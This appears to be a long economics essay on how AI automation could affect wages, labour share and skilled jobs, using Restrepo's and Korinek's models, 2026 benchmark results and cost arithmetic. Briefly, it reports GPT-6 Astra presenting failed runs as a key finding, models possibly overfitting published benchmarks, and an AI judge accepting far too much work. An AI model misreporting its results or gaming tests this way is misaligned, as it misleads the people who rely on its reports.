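A simple example is an economy in which output is K + √(K × L), where K is capital and L is labour. Machines can produce without people, but the more machines there are, the more each person adds to output. With one unit of labour and 100 units of capital, the wage is 5 and labour's share of income is 4.5%. With 10,000 units of capital, the wage is 50 and the share is 0.5%. Growiec's model has the same feature when people and machines are imperfect substitutes.

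In their 2026 model, Korinek and colleagues no longer assume perfect substitution. They treat a contract reviewed by AI and a contract reviewed by a person as two different products, with an elasticity of substitution of only 0.5. This seems too favourable to workers for routine contracts, since few clients would insist on having some of theirs reviewed by a person. It is more plausible for therapy or teaching. Wages may therefore fall much further in some professions than in others, even if AI can do the work of all of them.

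### What moves the threshold

In Korinek and Suh's model, the threshold of automation rises at a fixed rate, regardless of wages or investment. In others, such as *GATE* (2025), the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the computing used to train and run it. Investment then adds to the capital that supports wages but also speeds up automation.

Farboodi and colleagues make automation depend on data, which the economy generates through production. Let η, a number between 0 and 1, measure how strongly additional data improve machines. If σ is no more than 1/η, the economy moves towards full automation, and wages rise and then level off. Since 1/η is always greater than 1, this case includes every economy whose tasks are complements. If σ is higher, production can shift towards the tasks that machines already do well, so the other tasks never generate enough data to be automated, and wages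 grow without limit.

In this model, complementarity therefore harms workers in the long run. It requires the economy to keep plenty of the tasks that only people can do, and this work generates the data that eventually train AI to replace them.

High wages may also speed up automation directly. Nottingham accepts this as a serious objection to the hope that complex work will protect people, because the more such work pays, the more firms gain by automating it. Low wages weaken the incentive to automate, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argued. If the model's automation threshold responded to wages, both the rise and the collapse in wages might therefore be less extreme.

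### Lower wages or fewer jobs

Nobody is unemployed in Korinek and Suh's model. When labour is no longer scarce, the wage falls until firms want to hire everyone, and some people go back to doing tasks that machines can also do. Whether real workers would lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust.

Korinek and colleagues examine this in their extreme scenario for 2030. The table compares the wages of cognitive workers (those in management, professional, sales and office jobs) with what they would have been without AI.

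| How quickly cognitive wages adjust | Change in cognitive wages | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42% | 2.6% |
| Half the gap closes in a year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| Half the gap closes in about seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% |

The technology is the same in all three cases. If pay adjusts immediately, almost everyone keeps working but for much less money. If pay hardly adjusts, those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI, while almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed. The researchers use the middle case as their baseline. They note that economists disagree about how quickly wages adjust, but reason that pay becomes more flexible when a shock is large, visible and permanent.

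These figures describe a transition, during which displaced workers are looking for jobs in other occupations. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* finds that something similar can happen near full automation: as machines take over more tasks, fewer jobs need a person, but the average income from those that remain can hold steady or even rise. A profession could then shrink to a small fraction of its former size without its average pay falling.

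## A model in which people keep working but their share of income goes to zero

In Korinek and Suh's model, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour in any task that machines can do. In reality, a machine might need far more computing to rewire a house than to check an invoice. Because Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI allows for such differences between tasks, people in it can keep working even after AI is able to do everything. Their total pay can be higher than before AI existed, but their share of national income still falls towards zero.

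### Bottlenecks and supplementary work

The amount of each kind of work that gets done in Restrepo's model is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute that AI uses for it, and α is the compute AI needs to do as much as one person. The economy has AGI once α is finite for every kind of work, though it may still be too large for firms to afford. Restrepo assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit, and that enough of it can make up for a missing human touch.

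Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it to grow without limit too. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay below some ceiling. His examples include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

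By Restrepo's definition, work can be a bottleneck even if σ, the elasticity of substitution between it and other work, is above 1. Benzell suggested that such work is supplementary when he and Fradkin discussed the model on their podcast. But suppose output is (√X₁ + √X₂)², which has a σ of 2, and one person supplies the only unit of task 1. As the amount of task 2 grows from 100 to 10,000, the value of an extra unit of task 1 rises from 11 to 101, and it keeps rising without limit. Task 1 is therefore a bottleneck, although the economy could grow without any more of it. Work is supplementary only if its value eventually levels off.

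Concerts might be like this. Suppose output is

E + E × C/(E + C),

where E is the amount of energy produced and C the number of concerts. If one singer gives one concert, an extra concert is worth 0.83 when there are 10 units of energy and 0.98 when there are 100, but never more than 1.

### Why AI takes over every bottleneck

Output in an economy with AGI can grow without limit, because twice as much compute can do twice as much of everything. Suppose only people do some of the bottleneck work. The amount of this work can't grow much, because the number of people doesn't, so the value of an extra unit keeps rising. Compute does not become more valuable in its other uses once algorithms have stopped improving. Eventually, an extra unit of the bottleneck work is worth more than the α units of compute needed to produce it, and firms start using AI for it.

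This reasoning doesn't apply to supplementary work, because its value stops rising. In the concert example, suppose one unit of compute produces one unit of energy, and replacing the singer takes three units of compute. A unit of compute is then worth at least 1 when used for energy and at most a third when used for music, so the singer keeps the work forever. If replacing the singer took only half a unit of compute, AI would take over some of the singing once energy was plentiful. Supplementary work is therefore protected only if automating it also takes a lot of compute, which probably isn't true of customer support.

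Work that people value because a person does it, such as sport, may have no equivalent in compute. In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for a talk on the model, Restrepo doubts that such work could be a bottleneck. He points out that cultures reward different things, so the American football star Tom Brady would have been poor in Colombia. He also argues that even if everyone came to regard some art form as infinitely valuable, it would support growing wages for only a few people.

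### What comparative advantage still decides

Restrepo argues that AI can end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, even if it has a comparative advantage in only some of it. Suppose AI has a comparative advantage in making bread. If it left the wine to people, the economy would end up with ever more bread and hardly any more wine, because the supply of AI keeps growing while the supply of people does not. Ricardo's theory might seem to rule out AI making both, but his example of two countries and two goods implies only that at least one country specialises. If one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and AI corresponds to the larger country.

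People still specialise in whatever work saves the most compute. Restrepo measures a person's skill in compute-equivalent units, meaning the most compute it would take to replace them in any work they can do. For example, a lawyer counts as four units if replacing them takes one unit of compute in drafting and four in negotiating.

Once AI does some of every kind of work, hiring that lawyer has the same effect on output as adding four units of compute. If an extra unit of compute adds A to output, then

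output = A × (compute + everyone's compute-equivalent units),

and each person earns A times their own compute-equivalent units. Employers won't pay more, because they could buy the compute instead. The forum post *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* derives a similar result for ordinary capital and notes that such wages can be arbitrarily high if replacing a person takes enough capital.

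People earn less than this limit if their most compute-intensive work is supplementary and is not automated. Restrepo explains that firms leave this work to them because enough people already do it to keep its pay low. If their pay rose to the cost of the compute needed to do the work, firms would automate it.

### Two workers and a hundred units of compute

Suppose an economy has two workers, an accountant and an electrician, and output is the square root of X₁ × X₂, where X₁ is the amount of accounting and X₂ the amount of electrical work. Replacing the accountant takes one unit of compute and replacing the electrician takes four. Before AI, output is 1 and each worker earns 0.5.

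If the economy then gains 100 units of compute, it has the equivalent of 105 units, because the two workers count as another five. It gets the most output by dividing these equally between the two kinds of work, which gives 52.5 units of accounting and 13.125 of electrical work. Output is therefore 26.25, or 0.25 for each of the 105 units. The accountant earns 0.25, the electrician earns 1, and the owners of the compute receive 25.

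The table shows what happens with other amounts of compute, if AI knows how to do both jobs from the start.

| Units of compute | Output | Accountant's pay | Electrician's pay | Total pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 63% |
| 10 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 33% |
| 100 | 26.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 4.8% |
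| 1,000 | 251.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.5% |

The accountant's pay halves while the electrician's doubles, and both changes are complete by the time compute reaches three units. After that, wages stay the same and all further growth goes to the owners of compute. The title of Restrepo's paper, "We Won't be Missed", describes the later rows. If both workers stopped working when compute was at 100 units, output would fall by less than 5%, whereas before AI it would have fallen to zero.

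Wages in this economy depend only on how much compute one job takes compared with the other. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for both jobs, pay doesn't change. If they halve it only for electrical work, the electrician's pay falls from 1 to 0.71 and the accountant's rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains have between 80,000 and eight million times the capacity of all the computers. Computing capacity took about 16 years to grow its latest thousandfold, and at that pace computers would need roughly another 25 to 40 years to match people. This is only a rough guide to when labour's share would collapse, because AI may need far fewer operations than a brain for some jobs and far more for others. Restrepo also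 cites an estimate that computing capacity could ultimately reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

### Wages can grow if AI does research

Wages in the table stop growing because nothing improves except the amount of compute. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, so that output becomes

Z × A × (compute used in production + workers' compute-equivalent units),

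where Z is the level of technology. In the long run, Z grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, a number that measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 3 and compute grows by 30% a year, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 40%.

The formula implies that pay also grows by 10% a year, because better technology makes each worker's contribution more valuable. Restrepo's conclusion that supplementary work offers "Stable employment but no growing wages" therefore applies only if AI doesn't improve technology in other ways. The labour share falls to zero in either case, because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't.

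### Could people carry on as if AI did not exist?

Total pay in the two-worker economy rises from 1 to 1.25. Restrepo imagines some people moving to a "no-AGI zone" and producing everything the old way, and uses this to show that total pay can't fall below its level before AI.

Suppose the accountant and the electrician each spend 1% of their time in such a zone. With constant returns to scale, a small copy of the old economy is as efficient as the original, so the zone produces 1% of the old output, or 0.01. The rest of the economy loses 1% of current total pay, or 0.0125, because in competitive markets pay equals what people add to output. The zone is therefore not worth setting up. Total pay can't be lower than before AI, because setting up the zone would then raise total output, and competitive markets already arrange work to produce as much as possible.

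This protects total pay but not each person's pay. The accountant has lost half their income and might like to move to the zone permanently, but can produce nothing there without an electrician. The electrician can earn 1 outside, which is as much as the whole zone would produce, so nothing would be left for the accountant. But it would be easy to compensate the accountant, because a 1% levy on the income from compute would raise 0.25, enough to restore their old income.

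The proof also requires that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, the zone has to compete with AI for it. Restrepo notes that the combined income from labour and land still can't fall. But that condition would hold even if wages fell from 60 to 20 while rents rose from 40 to 90, which would leave tenants with lower wages and higher rents. Restrepo expects AI to help increase the supply of land and energy, and adds that people own land just as they own their labour. That is true of society as a whole, but land is unevenly distributed and some people own none.

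### A theorem about machines that get cheaper

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) had already proved that any kind of new technology raises average real wages if the price of investment goods, such as machines, doesn't rise relative to consumer goods. Even if that relative price rises, at least one type of worker must gain. If people can move freely between occupations, all workers gain. These results assume constant returns to scale, competitive markets and a constant interest rate.

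The proof is short if the economy makes only one good and has one type of worker. Total wages are whatever remains after firms pay for materials and machines:

wages = output − materials − (r + δ) × capital,

where r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose output is £100 and firms spend £40 on machines and nothing on materials, so workers receive £60. A new technology then lets the same people and machines produce £110. Firms may want more machines, but they buy them only until the last one adds just what it costs, and the cost per machine hasn't changed. The extra £10 therefore goes to workers.

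If machines and consumer goods are different products, higher machine prices can benefit the owners of machines at workers' expense. In Caselli and Manning's counterexample, some workers build machines and others use them to make consumer goods. A new technology makes machines much more productive in making consumer goods, but no easier to build. The price of machines rises, and average wages can fall. But Caselli and Manning noted in their 2019 paper that the price of machines had been falling relative to consumer goods.

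Other economists have questioned whether better or more plentiful machines generally raise wages. Sachs and Benzell, in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, find that more productive robots raise output temporarily but can lower wages by reducing demand for labour. Acemoglu (2024), in *Capital and Wages*, points out that the standard result that more capital raises wages assumes that more capital doesn't change which technologies people develop. The result may not hold if abundant compute encourages developers to work on replacing people.

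Caselli and Manning also acknowledge that their results could fail if production depends on a scarce material such as a rare earth, if technology raises interest rates, or if it lets firms charge higher mark-ups. They add that if robots were identical to people, wages and prices would both fall to zero in the long run, because nothing would limit production. Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model because compute always has another use. The theorem is therefore good evidence that partial automation can raise average pay for a long time, but little evidence about an economy in which machines can replace everyone.

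### Gradual change or a sudden drop

Restrepo distinguishes two ways of reaching the same long-run outcome. If compute is the constraint, AI can already do the work, but firms must wait until there is enough compute to make using it worthwhile. In the table above, which shows this kind of transition, the accountant loses income gradually while total pay rises to its final level.

When people can do several kinds of work, AI first takes over the kind that needs the least compute. Their pay falls gradually while they move out of that work, then rises again until AI reaches the next kind. Eventually, they are left with only the work that needs the most compute. Once pay for that work reaches the cost of doing it with compute, AI starts doing it too, but people keep working alongside it. Restrepo adds in his slides that AI may stay out of much of the economy for some time because compute goes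 to its most valuable uses, such as research.

If algorithms are the constraint, compute is plentiful, and firms adopt AI for each kind of work as soon as developers find out how to automate it. Suppose the two-worker economy has 100 units of compute from the start, and AI can do accounting before it can do electrical work.

| What AI can do | Output | Accountant's pay | Electrician's pay | Labour share |
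|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither job | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Accounting | 10.05 | 0.05 | 5.02 | 50% |
| Both jobs | 26.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.8% |

Once AI can do accounting, the electrician's pay rises tenfold, because electrical work is now scarce relative to accounting and only people can do it. When AI can do electrical work too, the electrician's pay falls by 80%. That is still twice what it was before AI, but an electrician who took out a mortgage when pay was at its peak may no longer be able to afford it. The accountant's pay recovers slightly, because compute now has a more valuable use than accounting.

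In this kind of transition, a skilled group's pay in Restrepo's model always drops suddenly when AI takes over the last of the group's work. He expects the real path to combine both constraints, and he thinks how to help workers share the risks is a central policy question.

Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the second kind of transition. He reports that construction workers on US data centres earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than those on other sites, and that some electricians earn $260,000. The comparison is reasonable, but much of the demand for electricians comes from building the data centres themselves, so a shortage of compute is also raising their pay. In the model, that premium is temporary whatever its cause.

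### Where the model may go wrong

Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partly automated economy to full automation. The electrician example justifies their caution, because total pay in the two-worker economy falls by three-quarters, from 5.07 to 1.25, when AI goes from doing one job to doing both. The no-AGI zone guarantees people only the pay they had before any automation. Restrepo's result is therefore consistent with Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which wages end up almost two-thirds below a starting level that automation has already raised.

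They also question constant returns to scale, because Restrepo's formula for output combines what the economy can make with how much people value it. Twice as much of everything may not be twice as good for people who already have all they want of some goods. People also care about positional goods, such as the house with the best view, which are valuable because others have less of them. In the two-worker economy, the workers' total pay rises by 25%, but their share of the money available to bid for such a house falls from 100% to under 5%. Some people also want fulfilling work for its own sake, and full automation could take it away.

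Restrepo's results also require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. Scarce materials are a concern in Korinek and Suh's model too.

Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power and use it to change how income is divided. Restrepo assumes that people receive what they add to output. If a few companies controlled both compute and the rules under which it competes with people, they might pay people less than that, and the no-AGI-zone proof does not rule this out. Restrepo suggests redistributing the income from compute, or treating compute as a public resource.

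Finally, Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing and does not model who pays for it. According to Thompson and colleagues, the computing power a dollar buys in microprocessors grew by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips, which AI uses, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If hardware and algorithms both stopped improving, the economy would have to spend twice as much to double its compute, and growth might stop. In the two-worker economy, labour would keep a third of income if compute stopped growing at ten units.

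*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* makes a similar point about capital in general. For the labour share to fall to zero, investing in more capital must remain profitable however much already exists. Rapid progress could make it unprofitable by making last year's AI obsolete. Suppose a computer costs £1,000, earns £300 a year and loses 40% of its value in a year, and investors want a 5% return. The computer would have to earn £450 a year, so they don't buy it. But if progress cuts the price of an equally good computer to £600 a year later, it would have to earn only £270, so they buy one. Obsolescence therefore seems more likely to delay investment than to end it.

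Thompson and colleagues expected some abilities to require far more compute. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which people score 62% on average. AI has since overtaken people on this test, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Cost has not been much of an obstacle either. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2, solved about half of the puzzles at $1.90 per puzzle, while the organisers paid human testers $5 per puzzle plus a fee for turning up.

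Their broader point about cost still applies to some newer tests. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar games, in a run that cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted.

Even if compute keeps growing, the labour share could take a very long time to approach zero. Benzell thinks there is a more than 90% chance that it falls sharply within a century of AGI, perhaps to 5–20%, but a less than 10% chance that it falls below 1%. Fradkin doubts that we can learn much about the next hundred years from results about the infinite future.

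### "Not worth the trouble"

Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Fortune's headline turned this into the claim that AGI won't automate most jobs "because they’re not worth the trouble". Lichtenberg reports further down that labour's share of income goes to zero and that much depends on who owns the compute. But readers who stop at the headline will see only the claim that most people keep their jobs. The model doesn't establish this, because it doesn't estimate how much work is supplementary or how much of that work would be too expensive to automate.

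The article also puts the computing power of all human brains combined at roughly 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is Restrepo's upper estimate for a single brain, so the article understates people's combined capacity by a factor of billions.

Firms automate even trivial work if AI can do it cheaply enough, so unimportant work is not necessarily safe. They may leave valuable work to people if replacing them takes a great deal of compute. A lawyer's or radiologist's work might not be worth automating because it is very hard for AI, in which case it may still pay well. Or so many people might compete for the work that their wages have fallen below the cost of the compute.

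## What AI can do without people at the end of 2026, and what it costs

Some of the disagreement about skilled jobs is about facts. The complementarity argument holds only if there is still some skilled work that AI cannot do alone, and the cost argument holds only if AI still costs more than people for some of the work it can do.

### Whole projects instead of exam questions

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI collected real freelance assignments to test AI, whereas many other tests use short questions with known answers. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the collection has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000.

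In the test described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025), an AI agent receives a client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators then judge whether a paying client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's version. The best agent in that paper succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, about twice the score of the next-best model listed in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

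Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the projects, so clients need people for those. But when a client accepts the AI's version outright, the freelancer has no task left on that project that could become more valuable.

Three other tests cover office work. *APEX Benchmarks*, from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write tests for AI, includes banking, law and consulting tasks that take several hours. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 professional tasks. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which AI must handle changing responsibilities for nine simulated hours and follow the organisation's rules without constant direction.

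| Test | Work | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) |
| APEX-Agents | Tasks in banking, law and consulting | 75.5% (Sonnet 5.5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks in 55 sub-industries | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| ORGWorld | Simulated workdays | 69.6% (Fable 5.2) |

Some published scores probably overstate what the models can do. GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers tasks from 44 occupations. When Mercor added tasks to it, the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 fell from 85.6% to 62.9%, while Fable 5's fell from 78.6% to 65.3%. Harder tasks could explain why both scores fell, but not why Fable 5 overtook Opus 5. Some models may have become better at the published tasks than at the work those tasks represent.

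Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI can do whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas a lawyer's client rarely arrives with a complete brief and all the right files. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the new model "almost" AGI, but he defines AGI as AI that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer. He notes that this excludes most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

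### Why two-thirds right is not enough

Epoch AI tried to automate its own work by giving six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

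Hong and her colleagues would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person had to examine the experiment itself to discover that this finding was false.

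The models have improved since, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in a second round in November met the standard for employees.

Anyone who uses a result that is 65% right still has to find the 35% that isn't, so it may save much less time than the score suggests. This is good evidence that people remain essential to such work for now. It also means a steady rise in scores could affect employment suddenly, because a firm can stop paying for a person's time on a task only once the AI's work is good enough to use. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

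### Famous problems and open-ended research

AI can do some work that people find very hard, while still failing at some easier work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. According to Hinchcliffe, Anthropic also reported that a system of about 1,000 AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising the theorem means writing out its known proof so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had needed more than 350 years to find that proof.

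AI has done less well when it also had to decide what to try. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. When Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and had to design a new one, it crammed too much information into the chart, while a staff designer produced a simple one.

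A program can check a formal proof, but nobody has a similar program for deciding whether an experiment answers the question it was designed to answer.

In the freelance projects, too, what is hard for people differs from what is hard for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

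Skilled workers therefore can't rely on the difficulty of their work to protect their jobs. If AI can already do some of the most complex work people do, there is also less reason to expect that workers can always move on to more complex tasks. The complementarity argument is stronger if it rests on work whose goals are vague or whose results are hard to judge.

### Cheaper results, expensive models

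The price of a fixed level of AI performance is falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price per token (a word or part of a word) may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance.

If AI costs 100 times as much as a person for some task today, a 10-fold annual fall in its cost would close the gap in two years. *The Price of Progress* also cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another. At 3.2-fold a year, closing the gap would take about four years. These figures cover only the cost of using a model. As in the computer-vision studies, fitting AI to a particular business also takes engineers' time, which doesn't get cheaper nearly as fast.

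Firms that want the best available results also pay much more than these falling prices suggest. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model has the top score on an index of nine tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It produced almost four times as much text as the median competitor. Anthropic will run it 2.5 times as fast for double the price, so such a task would take about 18 minutes and cost about $53.

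Whether $26.54 is expensive depends on whose time it replaces. A lawyer who costs a firm $120 an hour is cheaper only if they can do the task within about 13 minutes, while an assistant who costs $20 an hour has about 80 minutes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks, and they test models only in fields where they expect the best AI to matter most, such as law, finance and chip design.

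People may still lose the other tasks, because the high price of the best AI protects a worker only if nothing cheaper can do the job. Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on the tasks in banking, law and consulting, while the more expensive Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%. O'Shei recommends using the most expensive models only when cheaper ones fail.

### Scarce chips and falling prices

The argument from comparative advantage depends on compute being scarce, and at the end of 2026 it still is. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, even though the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

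But scarce compute has not kept AI's work expensive. In the example of the lawyer's memos, an AI memo costs v × c, where v is the value of a unit of compute and c is the number of units the memo needs. The shortage keeps v high, while better models and software reduce c. The estimates above suggest that v × c has been falling quickly for work of a given quality. The most a person can charge for the same work falls with it.

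The shortage could still protect people if it became severe enough to make v rise as fast as c fell. There is little sign of that so far, though the estimates come from test questions and may not hold for long professional tasks.

### When it pays to try AI first

An AI attempt that fails costs money and saves nothing. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a professional if the result isn't good enough. Let A be the cost of the attempt, V the cost of checking it, H the professional's price and p the chance that the AI succeeds. Trying AI first then costs

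A + V + (1 − p) × H,

which is less than H if

p > (A + V) / H.

The average project in the Remote Labor Index is worth about $583 and takes a professional 25 hours. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If checking the work were free and every attempt used the whole budget, an AI would need to succeed at least 26% of the time to be worth trying on every project. Fable 5 fell short of this, with a success rate of 15.8%. Fable 5.2 succeeds 41.3% of the time, so it would be worth trying on every project with the same budget.

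Two hours of checking at the professional's average rate of $23 an hour raises the break-even point to 34%, and four hours raises it to 42%, just above what Fable 5.2 achieves. The real cost of an attempt is probably lower, since the Center chose the budget so that not too many projects would use it up. Still, for such projects, the time needed to check the results can determine whether the AI is worth using.

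More expensive work is easier to justify giving to AI. For a project worth $2,000, with the same budget and two hours of checking, the AI needs to succeed only about 10% of the time. A longer project may take longer to check, but the AI is no more likely to fail at it. High pay alone therefore gives workers little protection, as the cost studies also found.

### What it cost to rewrite a large program

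In 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language, mostly with Claude Fable. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, the old version had about 500,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand.

Suppose the small team has four engineers who each cost $200,000 a year. Doing the work by hand would cost $800,000. With AI, 11 days of one engineer's time add about $9,000 to the $165,000. If three colleagues spent three months checking the new code, that would add $150,000, for a total of $324,000.

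| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time | $800,000 | $159,000 |
| AI use | 0 | $165,000 |
| Total | $800,000 | $324,000 |

The AI would have to be almost four times as expensive before doing the work by hand became cheaper. But in this example people account for about half the cost of doing the work with AI, so even free AI would only cut the total by about half. Any further savings would have to come from engineers spending less time directing and checking the work.

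The comparison relies on Sumner's own estimate of a year, and it leaves out the cost of any later faults and the risk of losing access to the AI. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls had made the model unavailable when the newsletter writer Gergely met Sumner.

The effect on employment depends mostly on what the firm would have done without AI. Sumner wrote that a rewrite by hand would have meant a year without bug fixes or new features. Few firms would accept that, so the AI may have done work that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Elastic demand saves jobs in this way, but this example doesn't show that people will keep the everyday programming work that firms now pay them to do.

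### Checking as a separate cost

A rewritten program is unusually easy to check, because the old version shows what the new one should do. Willison (2026) quotes a developer of the Ladybird web browser who used AI to translate 25,000 lines of code in two weeks, a job that would have taken months by hand. The developer required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte, which a computer can check at almost no cost.

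*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory around this difference. It distinguishes the cost of automating a task, which falls as compute gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, from the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time and experience. Its model divides work into four zones. The examples here are illustrations.

| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check it |
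|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Translating a program that has thorough tests | Summarising a million documents for a lawsuit |
| Hard to automate | Rewiring an old house | Judging whether a merger will suit two firms' cultures |

They expect pay to fall quickly for work that is complex but easy to measure, however much training it takes. Formalising a proof, for example, takes years of training, but a computer can check the result. They also expect the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check to widen, which would make checking the main limit on how much value AI creates.

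If they are right, this is good news for some skilled workers. Suppose a lawyer costs $120 an hour and takes two hours to write a contract, or one hour to check a contract that AI has written for $27. Using AI cuts the firm's cost from $240 to $147. Even if the AI were free, the contract would still cost $120 as long as the lawyer had to check it. The cost argument then still applies in a new form, because the remaining cost is the lawyer's time. The lawyer's checking also complements the AI's drafting, because there are more contracts to check when drafts are cheaper.

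But the firm will pay for the check only if it is worth more than it costs. If an undetected mistake would cost the firm $10,000, an hour of checking is worthwhile as long as more than 1.2% of drafts contain a mistake. If a mistake would cost only $3,000, the threshold is 4%. As AI becomes more reliable, the firm eventually stops checking, even if checking never gets cheaper. Catalini and colleagues warn that firms may stop too early, because other people bear some of the harm from mistakes. Checking therefore protects more jobs where courts, insurers or customers make firms pay for errors.

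### Can AI do the checking too?

AI can already do much of the checking when a test or rule settles whether work is correct. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes coding agents that regularly work on one task for more than six hours. The agents run the program, look for faults, fix them and try again, often while the company's engineers are asleep.

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because both may have the same blind spots. Suppose 10% of AI-written contracts contain a mistake, and a second AI catches nine mistakes out of ten. If the second AI's failures are unrelated to the first's, only 1% of contracts go out with a mistake. But if half the mistakes come from a blind spot that both models share, the second AI misses all of those, and 5.5% go out with a mistake. The firm may believe it has cut its errors by 90% when it has cut them by 45%.

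The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which opened the finished files and decided whether a client would accept them. Its researchers adjusted the judge until it matched human verdicts on earlier models, then applied it to two newer ones.

| Model | Success rate, human evaluators | Success rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

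The AI judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order but accepted two to three times as many projects as people did. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom and an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice that the picture didn't match it.

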